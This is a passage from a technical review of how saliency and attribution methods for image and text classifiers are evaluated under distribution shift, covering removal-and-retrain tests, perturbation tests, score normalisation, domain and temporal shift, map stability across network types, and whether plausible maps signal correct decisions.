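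Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, also distinguish between what the data contain and what the model uses. They identify another distortion, caused by negative attributions. Suppose a patch of fur raises a network's raw score for "husky" from 0 to 1 and its raw score for "wolf" from 0 to 2. With only these two classes, the probability of husky falls from 50% to 27%, so the patch gets a negative attribution for husky. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions, which leaves the patch in place. A retrained network can use the patch to recognise huskies, so accuracy stays high and the attribution method looks worse than it is.

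Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so high accuracy after retraining suggests that the ranking is good. On three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When the top pixels stayed instead, Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on every dataset. The team also tried retraining only the last layer, with 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, which is about 100 times faster. This also has the advantage of leaving most of the network that the map explains unchanged.

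The argument is slightly circular, since theory leads Cai and colleagues to expect Integrated Gradients to win, and they then count its win in favour of their tests. They also replace removed pixels with the reference input that Integrated Gradients uses, which probably gives it an advantage. But the method can still score poorly. They measured the gap in accuracy between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. On ImageNet, this gap was 21.5 for Integrated Gradients with a convolutional network, but only 3.3 with a transformer, where the method was nearly indistinguishable from random.

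Retraining tests also favour blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed maps without using the model or the data, so the processing couldn't add information about the model. It still often improved the ROAR scores. One likely reason is that a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing block.

Distribution shift also raises the question of which data to retrain on. Including X-rays from the new hospital makes them familiar to the network, which removes the shift under study. If the network is retrained only on X-rays from the old hospital, it gets used to grey patches on old X-rays but not on new ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras left out ROAR for this kind of reason, since they wanted to study classifiers with no training in the new domain.

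### Tiny perturbations in place of deletion

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid grey patches altogether. They change every pixel by the smallest possible step, 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the network's loss $L$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the change to pixel $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{255} \, \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The perturbation is a standard adversarial attack, a change too small to notice that is designed to make a network fail. Nieradzik and colleagues start from the fully perturbed image and restore the original pixels in the order of the saliency map. They rate a map higher when the probability recovers faster.

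The results look much cleaner than those from deletion. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, whereas under deletion it fell or stayed level in only 65%. In all 15 cases, the random map ranked last and an edge detector, which also ignores the network, ranked second to last. Rankings of the methods also agreed better across datasets and networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion.

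However, the test has a built-in preference for gradients. For such a small change, the increase in loss is approximately

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) \approx \frac{1}{255} \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so restoring pixel $i$ undoes a share proportional to the size of its gradient. The best order is then close to the order of the gradient map itself. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient map duly took the top two places on all three datasets. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available, but a test that measures the effect of tiny changes can only show that it is good at predicting the effect of tiny changes. It doesn't show what would happen if the shadow on a lung were absent.

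The perturbed images are also probably less ordinary than they look. Nieradzik and colleagues compare the perturbation to brightening the image by one step. But they note that many changes of this size have no effect on the output, while the attack succeeded on 95.8% of the chest X-rays. Since network gradients often point away from the data manifold, the perturbation may well be a large shift in the directions the network is sensitive to.

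### Counterfactual Training

Another option is to make the model familiar with missing features. Hase and colleagues first compared ways of removing words from a text, by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they either replaced each word with a special mask token or hid it from the model's attention mechanism. Setting the word's internal representation to zero was up to 10 points worse than the mask token. Replacing words with a language model's suggestions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural-looking texts. Perhaps a plausible but wrong word misleads a classifier more than an obvious gap does.

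Their main proposal is Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose very slightly. Accuracy on incomplete texts, however, improved by up to 22.9 points, and the way the words were removed hardly mattered any more.

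One objection is that a copy may have lost the words that justify its label. Hase and colleagues answer that a good model should learn to predict from the evidence that is left, taking into account that some is missing. This seems right, and it would also make the model less confident when little evidence remains.

After the training, the best comprehensiveness score that a random search could find on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. Some of the original score therefore seems to have come from how unusual the gaps were.

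Only someone who controls the training can use the method, and it explains the new model, not one already in use. It also addresses only part of the problem under distribution shift. A classifier trained on incomplete restaurant reviews has learned to handle gaps in them, but an incomplete film review is still outside its training distribution.

### Scores that change with the model's confidence

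Even if removal caused no shift of its own, raw scores from ordinary and shifted inputs wouldn't be comparable. A network is often less confident on shifted inputs, so there is less probability to lose. Suppose a network gives these probabilities of pneumonia as pixels disappear from two X-rays:

| Pixels removed | Ordinary X-ray | Noisy X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
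| 50% | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two rankings are equally good, in that removing the top quarter of the pixels causes 40% of the total fall in both cases, removing half causes 60%, and removing three quarters causes 80%. But whether the same pair of curves counts as evidence of degradation or improvement depends on which of two common scores is used. Comprehensiveness, the average fall over these three steps, is 0.48 for the ordinary X-ray and 0.24 for the noisy one, so the map seems to have become half as good. The deletion score, the average of all five probabilities, goes from 0.45 to 0.28, and since lower is better, the map seems to have improved.

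Dividing by the total possible fall removes the effect. Let $x_0$ be the blank input. Leaving aside the limits that keep the scores between 0 and 1, the normalised versions that Chrysostomou and Aletras use are

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R})}{p(x) - p(x_0)}, \qquad \text{NormSuff} = \frac{p(x_R) - p(x_0)}{p(x) - p(x_0)}$$

In the example, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.6 for both the ordinary X-ray ($0.48 / 0.80$) and the noisy one ($0.24 / 0.40$). One should rescale deletion and insertion scores in the same way before comparing them between, say, ordinary and shifted photographs of birds.

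Normalisation depends on the model's output for the blank input, $p(x_0)$, which may be arbitrary because a blank input is about as far from the training data as an input can be. If $p(x_0)$ is close to $p(x)$, the normalised score becomes unstable. With $p(x) = 0.15$ and $p(x_0) = 0.10$, a change of 0.02 in the output moves the score by 0.4. Normalisation also can't correct for a model that reacts more strongly to gaps in unfamiliar inputs.

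### Reviews from another domain

The clearest demonstration of this last problem uses text classifiers. Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned the language model BERT separately on six collections of reviews: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), restaurant reviews (Yelp), and Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own domain and on two others, giving 12 pairs of training and test domains with a shift. They ranked the words in every test text with five attribution methods and at random.

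They expected faithfulness to fall outside the training domain, as accuracy did. Instead, the scores often rose. These are the results for the classifier trained on Yelp, where F1 is a measure of accuracy, DeepLift is a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and scaled attention multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients:

| Test texts | F1 | Random: NormComp | DeepLift: NormComp | DeepLift minus random | Scaled attention: NormComp | Scaled attention minus random |
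| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.23, but the random ranking's score rose just as much, so DeepLift's margin over random stayed at 0.04. The rise is therefore not evidence that DeepLift became more faithful. The classifier apparently became more sensitive to the loss of any words, and normalising the scores by confidence did not correct for this.

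The other classifiers show the same pattern. The comprehensiveness of the random ranking was higher outside the training domain in 10 of the 12 pairs. DeepLift's was higher in eight, but its margin over random grew in only three, and in all three it was still no better than random. Scaled attention beat the random ranking everywhere, and its margin grew in six pairs, shrank in five and stayed the same in one. These results don't support a general claim that attributions become either more or less faithful on unfamiliar text. (For sufficiency, the random ranking improved in only four of the 12 pairs, so the problem isn't always an increase.)

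SST sentences average 17 words and IMDB reviews about 240, so the top 2% is less than one word in an SST sentence and about five in an IMDB review. A random ranking of the same texts also controls for this difference in length, because it removes the same number of words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method outside the training domain only if it scores above random, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify whether to subtract the random score or divide by it, and a conclusion that depends on this choice is weak. DeepLift's margin on the Yelp classifier is constant as a difference, but as a ratio it falls from 1.33 to 1.24 on SST and 1.21 on IMDB.

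### Texts from later periods

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, used the ratio in a study of text that changes over time. They trained BERT on six classification tasks and tested it on texts from the same period as the training data and from two later periods. The table gives the comprehensiveness of scaled attention, divided by that of a random ranking, for four of the tasks:

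| Task | F1: same period | F1: later | F1: latest | Ratio: same period | Ratio: later | Ratio: latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 89.1 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Misinformation | 71.1 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 2.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Amazon music reviews | 69.3 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 2.71 | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.3 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 2.52 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to these scores. It fell on news topics, even though the ratio rose slightly. On misinformation stories, accuracy held up but the ratio fell from 2.85 to about 1, so removing the top-ranked words did about as much damage as removing random ones.

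However, Zhao and colleagues also trained a second classifier on only the top 20% of words by scaled attention. On the misinformation stories, it reached an F1 of about 72 to 74 in all three periods and agreed almost perfectly with the original classifier. The top-ranked words therefore still contained enough information to reproduce the predictions. Perhaps the later stories contained more redundant evidence, so the original classifier could classify them without those words. The second classifier can't settle this, because it is a different model and shows only what information the words contain.

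Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict for sufficiency. On later Yelp reviews, gradient times input had higher sufficiency than DeepLift. But a second classifier trained on DeepLift's words matched the original predictions about 80% of the time, against 55% for one trained on the words from gradient times input. They conclude that sufficiency isn't a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, even without a shift. That may be too strong, since the two checks measure different things. Sufficiency depends on how the original classifier reacts to a few isolated words, which are unlike its training data, while the second classifier was trained on such fragments.

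### A removal test for shifted inputs

A test that compares attributions on ordinary and shifted inputs can avoid most of these problems at little cost:

1. Choose the replacement before looking at any attributions. Remove random features from both sets of inputs in several ways, and use the way that reduces accuracy least.
2. For each input, follow the class that the model predicts when nothing is missing. Record its probability for the intact input and for a blank one.
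3. Run the same test with random rankings of the same inputs, removing equally many features. For a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, use random blocks of about the same size as the blobs in its maps, since blocks and scattered pixels do different damage.
4. Normalise the scores by the difference between the intact and blank probabilities. Leave out inputs for which this difference is very small, and report how many remain.
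5. Compare the margins over random on the two sets, both as differences and as ratios. If the margin shrinks when the top features are removed, repeat the test keeping only those features. Redundant evidence can shrink the margin in the removal test even when the ranking is good, but it shouldn't stop the top features from doing better than random ones on their own.

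## Image classifiers on corrupted images, new domains and unseen classes

A classifier trained on 200 bird species must assign one of those species even to a picture of a sweet pepper. A saliency map of that prediction can't explain why the label is right, because all 200 labels are wrong for that picture.

### Maps of a forced choice

Suppose the network gives "cardinal" a raw score of 6 because the pepper is red, and gives each of the other 199 species a raw score of 0. The probability of cardinal is then $e^6/(e^6 + 199)$, or 67%. If covering the red skin lowers the cardinal score to 0, the probability falls to 0.5%. A map that marks the red skin is faithful because the redness made the network choose cardinal over the other species, but the map is not evidence that the image shows a bird.

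If the raw score of cardinal is instead only 0.1, cardinal still wins, but with a probability of 0.55%, against 0.50% for every other species. Training with a different random seed could easily have produced a different winner. A map can be faithful to this tiny difference, but such a map is practically meaningless to anyone who wants to understand the network. It may look just as vivid as the first map, because software usually stretches attributions to fill the colour scale. To tell the two cases apart, one can check whether covering the marked region changes the probability much, and whether retrained networks choose the same species.

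Even when a correct label is available, interpreting the saliency map of a wrong prediction often involves guesswork. *Uncertainty in AI* (2023) describes a network that labelled a chainsaw a padlock, with a map that highlighted mainly the engine and left out the saw. For another error, the paper suggests that the network mistook the edge of a hat for a beetle's horn or hind leg. Similar explanations could be given for almost any map, but this one could be tested by covering the edge of the hat and checking whether the prediction changes.

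### Insertion and deletion scores on unfamiliar images

The pepper comes from Gupta and colleagues, who measured how attributions change between CUB's birds and three shifted sets. They started with maps from HSIC attribution, which scores image regions by their statistical dependence with the output. An existing subset-selection method then ranked the regions by repeatedly adding the one that most improved an objective, which rewards confident predictions and penalises redundancy. These are the results with SLICO, a program that groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions:

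| Test images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion divided by deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 0.725 | 0.027 | 27 |
| NABirds | 0.523 | 0.017 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100, non-animals | 0.311 | 0.026 | 12 |
| CUB, transformed | 0.368 | 0.018 | 21 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that existing methods degrade severely, with insertion and deletion scores both dropping by up to 40%. Insertion actually fell by more than that, by 57% on CIFAR-100 and by 81% when they used a grid of square patches instead of SLICO regions. But the drop in deletion is not degradation, because a lower deletion score counts as an improvement.

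Both scores fall if the network simply becomes less confident. Gupta and colleagues report no accuracy or average confidence, and they use neither normalised scores nor a random ranking. The ratio in the last column can partly make up for this, because it stays the same if the probability falls by the same factor at every step. A worse ranking lowers insertion and raises deletion, so the ratio falls. A random ranking gives a ratio of about 1 if both tests replace pixels in the same way, because both then average over images with random parts missing.

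On NABirds the ratio rose, so lower confidence is enough to explain the result, and there is no sign that the rankings got worse. On the transformed birds it fell somewhat. On CIFAR-100 it fell by more than half, which lower confidence alone doesn't explain. (Subtracting the 0.5% that each species would get from an even split gives ratios of 32, 43, 15 and 29, in the same order.) The rankings for CIFAR-100 may well be worse, or the evidence may be spread more evenly. If every piece of a red pepper supports "cardinal", removing the best piece leaves plenty of others, and the deletion score stays high even for a perfect ranking. Testing a random ranking would help to decide between these explanations, because it would do nearly as well as any other if the evidence were spread evenly.

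How the image is divided also matters much more on unfamiliar pictures. Moving from square patches to SLICO regions raised insertion from 0.683 to 0.725 on CUB, but from 0.130 to 0.311 on CIFAR-100. The network's confidence in the intact pictures is the same for either division, so it can't explain this gap. Perhaps the selection method picks worse regions on a grid, or perhaps square holes disrupt the network's predictions more when the picture is already unfamiliar.

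The best evidence for real degradation comes from a second experiment, on the object detector GroundingDINO. With SLICO regions, an existing method, Visual Precision Search, scored 0.351 for insertion and 0.073 for deletion on COCO, a ratio of 4.8. On transformed COCO images, the scores were 0.044 and 0.030, a ratio of 1.5. The method's ranking of regions was therefore not much better than random, regardless of the detector's confidence.

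*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that removal scores also depend on whether one tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Gupta and colleagues track the predicted class, and the pepper has no correct class to track.

Gupta and colleagues also expect maps to be plausible as well as faithful. They write that a model that predicts "cat" should consistently highlight features such as ears and whiskers, even when the picture shows a dog, and they criticize the NABirds maps for often including background. But the network may have relied on the dog's fur or on the background, in which case a faithful map would highlight them.

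### Similar-looking maps from the wrong network

An older experiment compares maps of the same picture from different networks. Adebayo and colleagues took 190 images from Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and computed maps with a network trained on clothes. They then computed maps of the same images with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. A digit network has to call a shirt a digit, so its reasons should differ from those of the clothes network. The table compares its maps, and those of the ImageNet network, with the clothes network's maps:

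| Method | Digit network: SSIM | Digit network: rank correlation | ImageNet network: SSIM | ImageNet network: rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

VarGrad takes the variance of gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network.

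The maps are similar by SSIM, but for the first three methods their pixel rankings are unrelated. These methods did respond to the change of network, and the resemblance is mostly visual. Part of it probably arises because the clothes are shown on a black background. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives that background zero attribution, so the shirt's outline appears in every map. In another of their tests, random noise had an SSIM of 0.000003 with real maps, which makes 0.70 seem high. It would be fairer to compare 0.70 with the SSIM between maps of two different shirts from the same network.

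Adebayo and colleagues also reset the upper layers of a network to random values, and the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. The similarity of this method's maps across networks therefore looks like a real failure to reflect the model.

They also ran a study with 54 people, who played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. In the test of distribution shift, the dogs belonged to breeds absent from the model's training data. Participants didn't recommend the model, but their stated reason was its wrong labels, not the maps.

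Adebayo and colleagues trained another faulty model on images of dogs whose backgrounds gave away the breed, so it could get the labels right by relying on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't mark what they expected, but the median ratings were 2 for gradient maps and SmoothGrad and 3 for Integrated Gradients, and some people still recommended the model. Without wrong labels to go by, they were unsure what to do. Adebayo and colleagues note as a limitation that many people can recognise a dog's breed. It is unclear what users would do in a field where they can't check the label. The later fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues partly fills this gap, since it included professional analysts, and explanations didn't reliably improve their decisions either.

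Since 2020, most researchers have kept the network fixed and changed the image. The maps often change visibly in these tests. *AR2* (2025) reports that common corruptions such as blur and noise systematically displace the activation maps of convolutional networks, and that the displacement correlates strongly with the loss of accuracy. This correlation is weak evidence that the maps correctly show a network relying on the wrong regions, because the maps and the prediction come from the same final layers, and a disturbance there would change both.

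### Small changes to familiar images

A map that changes more than the prediction does is more suspicious. Tětková and Hansen, in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023), changed ImageNet photographs gradually, for example by rotating them further and further. They chose the range of each change so that the average probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% at one end. For each image they drew one curve for this probability and one for the correlation between the new map and the original, with both curves starting at 1. Their score is

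$$S = \frac{\text{area under the correlation curve}}{\text{area under the probability curve}}$$

A score below 1 means that the map's curve fell further than the prediction's. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the 391 images that it classified correctly:

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
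| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

(Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. The row shows the most stable of three versions.)

Tětková and Hansen aligned the maps before comparing them, but rotating a pixel grid blurs it slightly, which probably degrades speckled gradient maps more than smooth ones. Training the network on altered images made almost no difference.

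A weakness of the score is that the network may change considerably without visibly affecting the probability curve. With one competing class, for example, a fall in the raw-score lead from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.75%. A score of 0.47 therefore doesn't prove that the gradient map gave a false alarm. The comparison between methods is more reliable because all of them are scored against the same probability curve.

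Stability again did not guarantee faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation was among the most stable methods but scored low on a removal test, while the LRP versions did well on both measures. Tětková and Hansen point to earlier work which found that Guided Backpropagation largely reconstructs the image and depends little on the model. Such a map would change little when the image's brightness changes.

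Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (2026), studied skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They applied lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to all the test images. For ResNet-50 on the skin lesions, the average SSIM between the maps before and after was:

| Change | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
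| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Accuracy on the original images was 0.91. The Grad-CAM maps changed little when accuracy stayed near that level and much more when it fell. Some of that larger change is probably appropriate, because many of the maps produced after compression or noise are for a different diagnosis than the original maps.

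In the SmoothGrad column, similarity is nearly the same for a harmless change in contrast and for noise that lowered the network's accuracy by 18 points. It was also 0.62 under an attack that Repetto and colleagues designed to alter the maps. The likely reason is that SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise on every run, so two maps of the same unchanged image would also score about 0.62. If so, the changes to the images account for almost none of the difference between maps. Running SmoothGrad twice on each original image would show whether this is right, and any method with random sampling needs this control.

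The choice of measure also affected which method scored higher. For a vision transformer after JPEG compression, a transformer version of LRP had an SSIM of 0.76, against 0.42 for LibraGrad. When Repetto and colleagues smoothed the maps, scaled each to a total of 1 and compared them as probability distributions, LibraGrad scored 0.79 and the LRP version 0.59.

It is hard to say which corruption harms saliency maps most, because two corruptions at the same severity level, such as noise and fog at level 3, may differ in difficulty. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) uses ten corruptions at five severity levels. Four of them come from the standard collections of corrupted images, ImageNet-C and a similar set for CIFAR-10. Even after calibration, the paper's sensor faults at level 5 are often harsher than the standard corruptions at level 5. It is better to match changes by their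 effect on the prediction, as Tětková and Hansen do.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Maps from some networks are fragile even without any real shift. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of their measures is the largest change in a map over three slightly altered copies of a photograph, so lower is more stable:

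| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and EfficientViT-B2 are transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information between them using attention. ViT-B/16 applies attention across all patches at once, Swin-B applies it within small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses an approximation that needs less computation. RISE produces a saliency map by averaging random masks, each weighted by the network's output for the masked image.

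Map stability differs as much among transformers as between transformers and ResNet-50. Grad-CAM is slightly more stable on Swin-B than on ResNet-50, but about seven times less stable on ViT-B/16. Transformer maps are therefore not always less stable than ResNet-50 maps.

The figure of 17.18 needs some care because Grad-CAM++ computes its weights by dividing by a mixture of second and third derivatives, which can come close to zero. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the median was 2.0, but a few images with extreme values, the worst being 523, raised the mean to 18.1. On another transformer, MaxViT, the method produced no defined map for 78 of the 100 images.

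Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods on each network by the pointing game, using a box around the object. The rank correlation between networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM did especially badly on EfficientViT-B2, where 27% of the map's total lay on the object, compared with 58% on ResNet-50 and 18% for a random map.

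This is a loss of plausibility, and it is less clear whether the map is also unfaithful. Nishankar and colleagues found that the last layer of EfficientViT has unusually flat features, which may give Grad-CAM little information to use. But their main test of faithfulness found no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$). The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences may be due to size.

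Two medical studies found that saliency maps were more stable for transformers than for convolutional networks. *Instability and Interpretability Discrepancies Between CNNs and Vision Transformers in Keratoconus Detection* found that a transformer's maps for diagnosing an eye disease varied less between runs than a convolutional network's, but were less faithful. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) reported average stability scores of 0.81 and 0.90 for two convolutional networks, where 1 means unchanged. In that study, however, software kept adjusting the networks to the new tissue images, so the maps drifted because the model changed, and a faithful map should have changed with it.

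Because of these differences, a study of distribution shift should first measure how much the attributions from each combination of method and network vary across nearly identical images. If Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 already changes a lot under invisible noise, a similar change at a new hospital is not evidence that the change of hospital caused it.

### From photographs to medical images

Unlike small alterations, which keep the subject and the correct label, a new domain can change the objects, the camera and what counts as evidence all at once. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. It ranked the methods on six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability, and averaged the ranks. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to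 7.78 on CT scans. For a vision transformer, Grad-CAM came first on both. SmoothGrad was the best method for ResNet-50 on eye images but the worst for the transformer across the medical datasets as a whole.

Given these results, good performance on photographs isn't enough reason to choose a method for CT scans. But the results don't show that attributions degrade under distribution shift. Kowsar and colleagues used networks adapted to the medical images where such networks were available, and CT scans are ordinary inputs for those networks. They also kept only correctly classified images, as Tětková and Hansen did, which rules out unseen classes.

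One could photograph the same birds with two cameras to study a real change of domain with paired images. The lens, sensor and image processing would change together, while the correct species stayed the same. Taking a second photograph with the first camera would show how much the saliency maps vary without a change of domain.

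## Whether a plausible map means a correct decision

Hospital teams and outside reviewers increasingly inspect saliency maps before adopting software that reads chest X-rays, as Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) note in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* They also warn that a plausible map can accompany a wrong prediction. The argument for using maps as a safeguard goes roughly like this:

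1. Correct decisions rest on evidence in the right part of the image, and wrong ones often rest on something else.
2. A saliency map shows where the evidence lies.
3. A map that marks an odd place is therefore a warning of an error, and a map that marks the right place is a reason to trust the decision.

How much a map should change our confidence in a decision depends on how often wrong decisions also have plausible maps. Suppose a classifier is right in 40% of the cases where it reports pneumonia. If 90% of its correct reports and 50% of its wrong ones have a plausible map, a plausible map raises the chance that the report is correct to 55%, and an implausible one lowers it to 12%. If 90% of the wrong reports also have a plausible map, the chance stays at 40% whether or not the map is plausible.

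A wrong decision can come with a plausible map in several ways. The network may use the right area but misread it, as with the rib tumour that a commercial product marked correctly but labelled fibrosis. The right area may also contain a misleading clue. Or the map may be unfaithful and mark the lungs regardless of what the network uses.

People use the same argument to judge whole models, on the assumption that a network with plausible maps will also work well elsewhere.

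### Expert masks and generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from that assumption and ended up doubting it. They had images with expert masks $H$, which mark the region with the relevant evidence, and trained networks to ignore everything outside. One method, GradMask, penalises the gradient outside the mask, so it acts directly on the gradient map:

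$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = L + \lambda \left\lVert (1 - H)\, \frac{\partial\, |S_1(x) - S_0(x)|}{\partial x} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the scores of the two classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method, ActDiff, leaves the gradients alone. It shuffles the pixels outside the mask to make a second image $x_H$, and penalises any difference between the network's internal representations $h$ of the two images:

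$$L_{\text{ActDiff}} = L + \lambda\, \lVert h(x_H) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

The team also tried RRR (a close relative of GradMask), an adversarial method with the same aim as ActDiff, and plain training on the shuffled images.

On artificial images, networks with plausible maps mostly generalised well too. The task was to tell one cross from two, but in the training images the position of a box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer, and in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network got an AUC of zero. The penalties moved the attributions away from the box and raised the AUC. The network trained on shuffled images was an exception, because it generalised well although its maps still marked the box. Its training images contained no intact box, so training had not determined how it would respond to one.

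The relation broke down on real X-rays. In one task, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from the NIH and from PadChest, another public collection. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and in the test images 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the other task, the networks had to detect pneumonia, which went with one direction of the X-ray beam in training and with the opposite direction in testing. The masks were radiologists' boxes. The table shows the AUC and the overlap (IoU) between the mask and the top pixels of an Integrated Gradients map:

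| Training method | Hospital task: AUC | Hospital task: IoU | Beam task: AUC | Beam task: IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the beam task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its maps agreed less with the radiologists' boxes than before. GradMask's maps agreed more, but its AUC was no better than guessing. The hospital task is less clear-cut, with a rank correlation between AUC and IoU of 0.67 across the six rows, compared with −0.31 in the beam task. Six rows are too few to put much weight on either figure, and when Viviano and colleagues plotted every trained network separately, they found no positive correlation in either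 X-ray task.

The most likely explanation is that the misleading clue was spread across the image. Zech and colleagues found that most individual cells of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so keeping a network's attention inside the chest doesn't remove the clue. Such a network could have faithful, plausible maps and still fail at the next hospital. Viviano and colleagues point out that their methods can't remove clues inside the mask. They also caution that they used small samples and large shifts, so their results don't rule out a relation in other settings.

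There is some evidence of a link between plausible maps and correct decisions in ordinary photographs, where a misleading background is at least separate from the object. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier together with a second network, the masker. The masker learns to mark a region that makes the classifier confident by itself, while the rest of the image does not. The classifier learns to make its Grad-CAM maps match that region. This approach, ALIGN, was more accurate than six others on two collections of photographs, including on domains absent from training. Mask quality also mattered, since when the team blurred everything outside the mask, classifiers did worse with masks from a general-purpose segmentation program than with the learned ones.

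I don't think this contradicts the X-ray results. The learned masks follow whatever predicts the label, which may not be what an expert would mark. ALIGN includes another form of regularisation that may account for part of the gain. Hong and colleagues' theory also assumes that the relation between object and label is the same in every domain.

One of their theoretical results is also wrong as stated. It limits the change in mean squared error to at most four times the change in the average output, provided the average squared label stays the same. Suppose the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the object. A model that always outputs 0 in the training domain has an error of 1. If new backgrounds make it output 1 or −1 at random, the error rises to 2, although the average output is still 0.

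### Faults that nobody suspects

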